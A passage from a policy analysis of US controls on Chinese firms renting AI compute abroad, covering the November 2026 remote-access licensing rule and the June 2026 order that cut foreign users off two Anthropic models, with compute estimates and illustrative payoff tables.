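| INF Tech, Indonesia | about 2,300 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Tencent, through Datasection | up to 15,000 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

These figures could easily be off by a factor of two. INF Tech's chips are a slightly faster version of the B200, and accounting for that would raise its total to about 1.8 × 10^25. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly double all three figures.

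*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the training of GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation at around 10^25 operations. INF Tech could therefore train a model comparable to the leading ones of 2023. Tencent could just reach 10^26, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. Outside estimates put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A training run of that size would take Tencent about 14 months and INF Tech nearly eight years. Developers rarely publish figures for their newest models, but the largest runs of 2026 were probably bigger.

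Tan is therefore right that INF Tech had enough chips to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Tencent's position is less reassuring. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching Grok 4 in December 2026, 17 months after its release, would take about 1.15 × 10^26 operations. Tencent could perform them in a little over three months if it kept up with the best training methods.

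Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent in total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that they rent the equivalent of between 670,000 and 9 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. Even that much would raise the compute available to China by more than 60 percent. It would also be slightly more than the whole Hong Kong stockpile of H200s, which have about the same raw speed as H100s.

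King also points out an inconsistency in American policy as of May 2026. Licences reportedly limited each Chinese customer to buying 75,000 H200s, but the same customer could rent any number of chips, even newer and faster ones.

### What a cut-off can and cannot undo

If a supplier ended Tencent's lease on the day a training run finished, Tencent would lose access to the chips and any service running on them, but it would still have the model. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each is a one-terabyte file, which Tencent could copy over a fast commercial connection (10 gigabits a second) in about 13 minutes. The supplier could in principle limit outgoing data, as the Diffusion Rule required for American models stored abroad. But those limits protected the owner's weights from thieves, whereas here the customer owns the weights, and few customers would rent from a supplier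 that refused to hand them over.

Ending the lease partway through a training run does more harm, but the harm is limited because developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model in case hardware fails. A company that lost access on day 60 could continue from its latest copy if it found enough chips elsewhere.

A customer cut off from rented chips would mainly lose the ability to run models on a large scale. By King's lower estimate, rented chips make up about three-eighths of the compute available to Chinese companies, so losing them would be a serious setback. If advanced AI is a superweapon, how much protection a cut-off offers depends on what makes AI decisive. In the feedback loop that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the danger comes from 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at great speed. Those copies need a great many chips, so withdrawing them would slow the loop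 even if the customer kept the weights. However, if one copy of a model could find a way into a country's power grid, a few chips would be enough to run it, and a cut-off would come too late.

China's policy makes a late cut-off less effective. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, cites reports that officials have told Chinese laboratories to run their models on Chinese chips, while considering H200s for advanced research. A company that trains a model abroad on American chips and runs it at home on Chinese ones already has what it needs by the time the lease ends. China still doesn't have enough domestic chips for everything its companies want to run, so running models at home protects only part of their business.

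Tan warns that Washington could cut off all of China's access only once, because Beijing would respond by speeding up its efforts to do without American chips. Washington might therefore use up the threat for a minor gain if it acted too early, or find that China already had a finished model if it acted too late. To time the cut-off well, officials would need to know how close a customer was to a dangerous capability. Cloud companies generally say they do not examine what their customers run, although Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so.

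### China's chip industry and the loyalty of customers

Supporters of sales and supporters of renting both argue that Chinese companies using American chips will buy fewer Chinese ones. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues for sales on the grounds that depriving China of American chips pushes it to develop its own more effectively. RAND's commentary claims that renting would bring similar benefits.

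Neither policy can do much to slow Huawei while it is selling every chip it can make. Tan reports that Chinese providers face a severe shortage of domestic AI chips for export, which suggests that Huawei lacks manufacturing capacity rather than customers. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia then adds to its computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Controls on chipmaking equipment are likely to matter more because they affect how much Huawei can produce.

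Once Chinese factories can meet demand, rented American chips could start to take customers from them. But Beijing can intervene then too, as it did with the H200. Tang and Tran cite reports that it allowed some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones, in a 70:30 ratio. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) concluded in June that American companies would no longer dominate the Chinese chip market, because Chinese authorities would not let domestic companies buy the chips Washington had approved.

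Beijing has been more tolerant of American chips outside its borders. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each company's H200 allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies thus get American computing power for training while Huawei keeps a protected market at home. Renting fits this policy, so it probably does little to slow China's chip industry. A ban on renting might also speed that industry up less than the ban's opponents fear, because Beijing is already pushing hard for Chinese chips.

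The argument about loyalty rests mainly on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Developers have used it for nearly two decades, and rewriting programs for another company's chips takes time and money. Just Security acknowledges that this creates some attachment, but points to American companies that moved away without political pressure. Anthropic trained its early models on Nvidia chips and then shifted most of its work to Amazon's and Google's chips, and Google DeepMind also moved to Google's. Huawei is building software to run CUDA programs on its own chips, which would make leaving Nvidia even easier.

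Renting could make customers less loyal than buying, because a customer that rents has no expensive hardware to write off when it leaves. A long contract obliges it to stay for a few years, but the obligation ends on a known date. And a customer that knows it could lose access next month has a strong reason to look for a safer alternative. Tang and Tran similarly argue that each new monitoring check gives customers another reason to own their chips, which can shorten the time the supplier has influence over them.

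So far, the evidence supports renting computing power more as a way to limit risk and earn money than as a way to shape China's industry.

### Renting to partners

When customers are in partner countries, Washington worries more about what might happen to the chips than about what the customers will do. If a Gulf state's companies use chips in Texas, that state's government cannot seize them, smugglers cannot divert them and Iranian missiles are unlikely to reach them. The American operator of a data centre in Abu Dhabi could also cut off customers in normal times, but the chips there could still be seized, smuggled or hit by missiles.

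Renting is more demanding for the partner, which would depend on a foreign government for computing power that its banks and hospitals use every day. The partner would also miss out on much of the construction and jobs, and on the chance to export AI services, which is G42's goal. Tang and Tran observe that owning hardware can be cheaper and more predictable than renting it, and less exposed to policy changes.

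Washington could reassure customers by promising to end service only for stated reasons, such as a customer passing access to China, and only after notice. But 90 days' notice is long enough for a complete training run. A better contract would give long notice for running models and little or none for training large ones. A supplier should usually be able to tell the two uses apart, since a large training run keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks. Hospitals running models would then have time to find another provider, and the supplier could still stop a dangerous training run before it finished.

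Some partners rent out computing power rather than renting it themselves. Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia earn money by hosting chips that Chinese companies rent. In these cases the United States has sold the chips to a partner, which has rented them to a rival, so the company that can end the service would lose a customer by doing so.

A company that rents out computing power may not deal directly with the final customer. Almost all of Datasection's income from AI infrastructure comes through one intermediary, NauNau Japan, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. Datasection describes the final customer as one of the world's largest cloud providers but does not name it, citing confidentiality. RAND's commentary counts customer checks among the advantages of renting, but they are much less useful when the customer's identity is confidential.

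### When a lease amounts to a sale

A lease works as a hedge only if the supplier can end it before the customer gets what it wants from the computing power. This is easiest when the operator is subject to American law, the contract allows service to end at short notice, and the customer has no other chips to run its models on.

The amount of compute matters as much as the right to end the lease, and it depends on how long the customer uses the chips as well as how many there are. On the assumptions used above, a customer needs about 14,300 B200s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, about 3,500 to do it in a year, and about 700 to do it over a five-year contract. A limit on the number of chips therefore gives little protection unless the supplier also checks how long the customer uses them for one project. The limit would also have to fall as training methods improved.

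A lease is close to a sale if a foreign company owns the chips, the tenant has reserved them for most of their useful life, and the tenant can train a model on them and then run it at home. The United States then faces much the same danger as if it had sold the chips to the tenant, but most of the rent goes to the foreign company. In the invented Gulf example, renting was no longer better than denial on minimax regret once its payoff in the superweapon world fell to 20, and a lease on these terms could easily have a lower payoff than that.

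A lease that starts as a hedge can also stop being one. A Chinese company with no chips of its own depends on its supplier for all its computing. Three years later, it may have enough Huawei chips to run its models without help, and the same lease would then give the supplier much less influence.

An Indonesian company controlled the chips INF Tech leased, so the risk was modest mainly because the lease was small. Tencent's lease was large enough to matter, and it ran through a Japanese company and an intermediary. American law allowed both leases. Until November 2026, Washington had no general rule requiring exporters to seek a licence because a foreign data centre served Chinese customers.

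## The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, held that renting out computing power was not an export. It took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley Rein. A company could therefore rent a Chinese customer access to a chip that it could not legally ship to China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the bureau was still working out how Chinese firms rented chips this way, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

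Three months later the bureau issued an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and was open for public comment until 19 January. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of the bureau, as the department stated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The phrase "super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence" throughout because of an executive order on terminology, and it does not commit the government to predicting that AI will be a superweapon.

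### Who needs a licence

The rule regulates the rental of computing power by controlling the movement of chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company is covered if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the requirement by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The rule also covers indirect access, which should include arrangements like Datasection's, where an intermediary stands between the data centre and the final customer.

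"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An operator must add up the computing power across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise, it could split one large cluster among several connected buildings and count each as a small service.

The requirement also applies after delivery. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legal status of these earlier deployments are open to dispute.

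The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that shops and social media companies show their users. ByteDance may benefit a lot, since TikTok depends on one. The access must be exclusively for recommenders and is subject to reporting, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). But the same chips can train a language model, so someone has to check how they are used.

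A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres*).

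An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent more than the threshold amount to ByteDance there. A Malaysian company needs a licence to receive the chips, even if its only customers are Malaysian hospitals.

### The threshold in chips

An Nvidia B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying 2,250 by 16 gives 36,000 TPP per chip, so 333 B200s fall just below the threshold and 334 exceed it. At the price Indosat paid for the chips that INF Tech uses, 333 would cost about $14 million. The table applies the same conversion to the three leases described earlier.

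| Customer and location | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | about 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, through Datasection | up to 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

INF Tech's version of the chip is slightly faster, so the company's multiple is closer to eight. The control on remote access applies worldwide, so Tencent's lease needs a licence even though neither Japan nor Australia is among the five countries.

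A customer just below the threshold can do little frontier AI development. Under the assumptions used earlier for the leases, 333 B200s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights.

However, the effect of a fixed threshold will change over time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, in two years 333 chips will achieve as much as about 2,700 do now, which is more than INF Tech has. In a superweapon world, officials would have to keep lowering the threshold. In a general-purpose technology world, ordinary companies would want more computing power every year, so the threshold would catch more harmless customers.

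Customers may also be able to stay below the threshold by splitting their orders. Training one model at several sites is difficult because the sites have to exchange data constantly, and connecting them would probably make them linked data centres. A finished model is easier to run at separate sites. A Chinese company could rent 300 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and send each a tenth of its users, giving it 3,000 chips without any operator crossing the threshold.

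### Computing power inside the United States

The rule does not cover data centres on American soil. A sale of chips within the United States is not an export, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They may also rent from American companies.

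The Remote Access Security Act would let the government close this channel too. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, but it had not become law by early December. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would give the bureau authority over foreigners' remote access to export-controlled technology through the internet or cloud services. The bureau could then require cloud companies to verify their customers, with civil and criminal penalties for those that did not. The act would not restrict anyone until the bureau wrote regulations under it.

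In May 2026, Tan argued that a ban on Chinese companies renting chips abroad should come together with a ban on renting them inside the United States, because the first ban alone would encourage those companies to rent there. That shift might be a better hedge, because American operators would hold the chips on American soil.

Chinese companies may not want to make the move, though. Tan thinks they have preferred other countries mainly because Washington has more legal and practical power to gather intelligence inside the United States. If so, the companies doing the most sensitive work would be the least willing to come.

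### Arguments over closing the channel

Supporters of cloud controls argue first that it is inconsistent to forbid a Chinese company to buy a chip while letting it use the same chip over a network. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule when it came out, saying in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it closed loopholes China had exploited for years.

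This argument shows that the two policies should match, but not which one should change. Washington could instead have made them match by selling China the chips. The argument also leaves out the supplier's power to end a lease, which is the reason for treating renting differently from selling.

Their argument about bargaining power is stronger. Washington has already traded export controls for Chinese concessions, including continued access to rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. An offer to license a chip slightly better than China's own is worth little to a company that can rent a much better one in Malaysia. Blocking such rentals should make the offer more valuable. Tan notes that this leverage is declining anyway, because Beijing is pushing its companies towards Chinese chips.

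Opponents' best-known objection is Tan's warning that Washington can cut off China's access only once. This objection applies most directly to a sudden, complete ban. Under a licensing system, the bureau can tighten or relax access one customer at a time. But Beijing now has public notice that access may end, and Chinese companies can start preparing for that regardless of how the bureau rules on their applications.

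Another objection is that renting lets the United States see what Chinese developers are doing. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. That information could help officials judge how close a Chinese laboratory was to a dangerous capability, and therefore when to cut off its access. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question.

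The objection is weaker against the November rule than against the Remote Access Security Act. INF Tech and Tencent rented through foreign companies, where American surveillance powers are more limited. Washington might learn more than it did before from licence applications for such leases, since data centres must now investigate who owns their customers. It would lose much more information by closing American data centres to Chinese customers.

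Retaliation is a more immediate danger. In 2025 the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Partly in response, and partly because of American tariffs, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare-earth exports. A one-year truce suspended both the extended controls and the rare-earth restrictions. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. On 17 November 2026 its Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures against the new rule, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights.

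If AI is a general-purpose technology, losing magnets could easily cost the United States more than Chinese leases were worth. If AI is a superweapon, Washington might accept that loss to slow a rival, although a magnet shortage would also weaken the US armed forces.

Opponents also fear that partners will turn to Chinese suppliers. Tan expects the Southeast Asian market for data-centre space to grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Checking customers costs money, and operators there may decide that Chinese chips are less trouble. Huawei has few chips to export now, so the risk is greater later in that period.

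Host governments have their own reasons to object, since they lose revenue and have to accept American rules on their territory. Washington has also threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and lower status under American export rules. It could therefore penalize Malaysia for a Chinese tenant's evasion even if Malaysian companies wanted the chips for ordinary business.

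### Enforcement and smuggling

The rule depends on operators knowing who their customers are. Tan warns that customers can hide behind shell companies and disguise their location. Tan also cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the bureau already struggles to enforce controls on hardware.

Smuggling makes this harder. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, which is 1.5 times the power of the planned Stargate UAE cluster. One sign is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made, so the difference includes servers that passed through countries such as Malaysia. It also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to ship, but average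 prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for units from Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that many contained AI chips.

If Chinese companies can no longer rent chips, some may pay more for smuggled ones. For the United States, a smuggled chip is worse than a rented one, because nobody can switch it off or see who is using it. Closing the rental channel without stopping smuggling could therefore leave Washington with less control over some of the computing power China uses.

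The government has begun to act on this. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist in late November. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium adds that the department had reportedly stalled Megaspeed's listing for months.

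### What closing the channel could gain

Rhodium also estimates how American policy could affect the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In one scenario, President Trump makes a deal that channels Chinese renting through the big American cloud companies. In the other, the government enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives Rhodium's estimates of the ratio in 2030.

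| Policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement gives the larger lead in both columns. Its opponents would answer that the policy affects which column applies, because strict controls push China to make more chips. If they are completely right, and strict enforcement always leads to fast growth and renting to slow growth, the ratio in 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy.

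Even then, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in the meantime. Rhodium puts the ratio for 2027 at 12 to 1 under strict enforcement and 7 to 1 under renting. That difference could be decisive if a superweapon arrived around then, but if AI is a general-purpose technology, the larger lead would probably not justify years of lost rent and a dispute over magnets. The strict scenario also includes action on smuggling and H200s, so the November rule alone would produce only part of the scenario's gains.

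Rhodium thinks the administration will most likely commit to neither policy, because it fears retaliation and influence in the White House keeps shifting. Beijing would continue to pursue self-reliance anyway. The result could easily resemble the half-denial in the invented Gulf example, where the restrictions annoy customers without being strict enough to protect the lead.

### Licensing on terms or a return to denial

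Officials will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, which leaves room for a real middle option. Case-by-case review has led to large approvals before. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chip sales to China. The bureau then approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell. But this is weak evidence about the remote access rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote for a different purpose.

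Companies have so far behaved as if the answer will be no. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans. These reports are second-hand, but the reaction makes sense, because a bank that finances a data centre because it has a seven-year Chinese lease has to worry about a refusal at any point during that lease.

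As of early December 2026, the rule is closer to denial for large leases outside the United States. The domestic channel is most of what remains of the middle option, and the Remote Access Security Act would allow the bureau to close it.

Decisions on existing leases will give the first good evidence of what officials intend. INF Tech's lease should be among the easier to approve, because it is small by frontier standards and the company develops AI for finance and health. If the bureau refuses it, or leaves the application unanswered past 17 February, the licence requirement is a ban in practice. ByteDance's lease is harder to approve because it covers nearly 16 times as many chips. An official trying to preserve the middle option might approve fewer chips, or allow ByteDance to run models on them but not to train large ones.

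The terms of any approvals will matter as much as their number. A one-year licence for an operator under American law, with required reports on long training runs, would preserve the power to cut the customer off, while a licence lasting a whole seven-year contract and requiring only the customer's name would give up most of that power. If the bureau approved leases only through American companies, its policy would be close to RAND's proposal to rent chips instead of selling them.

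How quickly Washington approves applications from the five countries when no Chinese customer is involved will show how the policy treats partners. If a Malaysian university gets its chips within a few weeks, Washington is still spreading the technology to partners while denying it to rivals. A year's wait would put much of the burden of a policy aimed at China on Malaysia, and give it a good reason to consider buying from Huawei.

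## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, Washington ordered foreign users cut off from two AI models that Anthropic ran for customers around the world. This was a much faster way to end foreign access to American AI than the rule that followed in November. Because Anthropic kept both the chips and the weights, the episode is the best available test of how useful a supplier's control is.

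### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

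Officials feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model in cyberattacks. A senior White House official, cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, described export controls as "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, supported the order and called the problem serious but easy to resolve.

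Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details, that the weakness officials had described to it was minor, and that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic argued that hardly anyone could release a new model if the government held every company to this standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, partly because these had taken good tools away from defenders.

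Outsiders could not easily tell which side was right. Most of the public technical evidence came from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The government had published neither the order nor its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners", American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign staff and Anthropic's could use it again too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not exempt Fable 5.

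On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement altogether. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for new models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, though Anthropic was still seeking approval for more of its Mythos 5 partners, including foreign ones. The department reserved the right to bring the requirement back "should circumstances change". According to Spencer Fane, the department's letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice or an appeal.

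### Speed without selectivity

The cut-off took effect within hours, and the government reversed it in under three weeks. If foreign customers had owned the chips and held the weights, a letter to Anthropic would not have stopped them. Being able to reverse the decision was as useful as the speed, because officials could act before they knew how serious the problem was and correct themselves later. They could stop further use, but they could not recover what users had already learned or copied.

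The cut-off was much less effective at targeting the right people. One of the two legal provisions in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia. Yet the order covered every foreign national, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, so it treated a Canadian hospital the same as a Chinese spy agency. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so Americans lost access too.

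Companies that used the models through other firms' cloud platforms also lost access, because the order bound the models' supplier. The order also cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals in Britain had been piloting the technology.

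An indiscriminate cut-off is also a weaker threat. If the US government has to cut off American companies to stop a foreign spy, it may hesitate to use the power in the kind of emergency it was meant for.

The legal basis was also uncertain, because the letter treated access to a model as an export, although the bureau had long viewed cloud services differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority plausible, while the Harvard essay called a central part of the argument "a considerable stretch". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. A partner would therefore learn little from American law about the risk of another cut-off.

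### How partners reacted

G7 leaders met in France within days of the order. French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", Newsday reported. He warned that American companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, and promised more money for French AI as insurance. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

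Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thought the reaction went too far. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argues that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. His reading of the motive is fair, since the order hit Americans too. But a hospital choosing software cares mainly about how likely it is to lose the service, because an accidental cut-off is as disruptive as a hostile one.

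Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, list three models that appeared soon after the order and see all of them as responses to it. One came from the Chinese company Z.ai, one from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, and one from the Japanese laboratory Sakana, which advertised freedom from export controls. The advertising probably was a response, but developers take longer than a day or two to build a model, so the models must already have been nearly ready when the order came.

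Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) reached about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. Their share had been below 2 percent in late 2024. Most of that growth came before June, so it shows that alternatives were already popular, not that the order drove customers away.

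Surveys of companies do not show a clear change either. In heise's *Cloud dependency*, 83 percent of 155 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland thought a cloud provider might realistically cut them off, and only 57 percent had an exit strategy. They answered between December 2025 and January 2026, before the order. *Deutsche Cloud* (2026), from the German industry association Bitkom, found that 85 percent of companies thought Germany too dependent on American cloud providers, up from 78 percent a year earlier. Bitkom published it five days after the order, so most of the companies had probably answered before then.

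The best evidence from after the order is a July survey of 5,600 German firms by the ifo Institute, an economic research centre. Kiara (2026) reports that 88 percent used American cloud services, software or AI, but only 32 percent considered their dependence very risky. Among firms aware of the risks, 42 percent planned no countermeasures. Those that acted mostly chose cheap steps, such as switching to a European or open-source product. None of these surveys asked the same firms the same questions before and after June, so they can't measure the order's effect. They suggest, however, that firms had not begun leaving American providers in large numbers by July.

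### The cost to the hedge

An invented example shows how a customer can lose trust without leaving. Suppose an American model is worth 100 points a year to a bank, and an open-weight model on the bank's own computers is worth 85. A cut-off costs the bank 60 points. For 5 points a year it can keep the open-weight model ready as a fallback, which reduces the cost of a cut-off to 10. If q is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, the bank's choices are worth:

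- American model alone: 100 − 60q
- American model with a fallback: 95 − 10q
- Open-weight model alone: 85

The bank relies on the American model alone when q is below 0.1 and pays for a fallback as well when q is higher. It never does better by dropping the American model altogether. If the June order raises the bank's estimate of q from 0.02 to 0.15, the bank remains Anthropic's customer, but Washington loses most of its leverage because the bank would lose only 10 points, instead of 60, if Washington carried out its threat.

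Spending on fallbacks would therefore be an earlier sign of lost trust than falling sales, and it was still modest in the ifo survey.

The fallback also changes what partners want to buy. A government needs chips it can count on to run a model at home, so doubts about hosted access increase demand for chips sold outright, which Washington cannot withdraw.

### What dependent states can do for themselves

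According to The Decoder, European experts disagree about whether Europe should invest heavily in its own AI or secure access to American AI through contracts and trade policy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper published in August, examines how far countries outside the United States and China can achieve "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a state's own control.

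They conclude that training models at the frontier is out of reach for states with little AI capability today. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion. Training costs keep rising, and even the lower of the two rates they cite, 2.4-fold a year, would multiply them by almost 14 in three years. Britain has strong researchers, but its main AI supercomputer runs on about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

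Pooling money is of limited help with rising costs. If ten countries split the cost equally, each would pay a tenth, but with costs growing 2.4-fold a year, each country's share would reach the original full price in under three years. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend shared computing centres mainly for running and adapting models, which small states could not afford to do as well on their own.

Running models domestically is far cheaper than training them. By one estimate, secure domestic computing for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than ten million. Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 chips. That many would cost just under $3 million at the price Indosat paid for the chips that INF Tech uses, though a government with heavy use would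 need many more.

Open-weight models have their own weaknesses as insurance. The best of them still trailed the leading closed models on cybersecurity tasks in July, and users can remove their safeguards. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing future models, and by July Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, maintain enough computing power to run the models, and practise switching to them. They also recommend using at least two other suppliers, preferably from different countries. The US government has given its own national-security agencies similar advice.

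Access to the newest American models is the one thing dependent states cannot build, so they have to negotiate for it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest they seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access ends.

Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski expect frontier AI to lead to similar duplication. But a completed satellite system remains useful for years, whereas a frontier model is soon out of date, so Europe may want an AI equivalent of Galileo just as much and still not manage to build one.

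### The trouble with promising

If Washington promised never to cut partners off, American AI would be worth more to them, and they would spend less on alternatives. But the promise would constrain Washington most if advanced AI proved to be a superweapon, because Washington would then most need the power to cut off access. If partners suspect that Washington would break the promise in that case, they will trust the promise less from the start.

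The table compares the choices using the invented Gulf decision. Its first row is the original renting option, and the other three are new versions of that option, also with invented payoffs.

| Terms of renting | Superweapon world | General-purpose technology world | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners trust the supplier without a promise | 55 | 75 | 25 |
| Partners distrust the supplier, no promise | 55 | 55 | 35 |
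| Limited promise, with an exception for emergencies | 50 | 75 | 30 |
| Absolute promise | 20 | 85 | 60 |

Once partners distrust the supplier, a limited promise improves the hedge because it recovers most of the lost business while giving up little protection. An absolute promise, however, makes renting no better than denial when judged by minimax regret.

Distrust can also push officials towards selling chips. For an official who puts the chance of a superweapon at 30 percent, renting has an expected value of 55 when partners distrust the arrangement, below the 63 from selling. The limited promise raises the value of renting to 67.5, making it the best choice again. These results depend on the promise having a workable exception. The exception must be narrow enough to reassure partners and wide enough to cover a real emergency, so it is hard to draft.

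### Partial remedies

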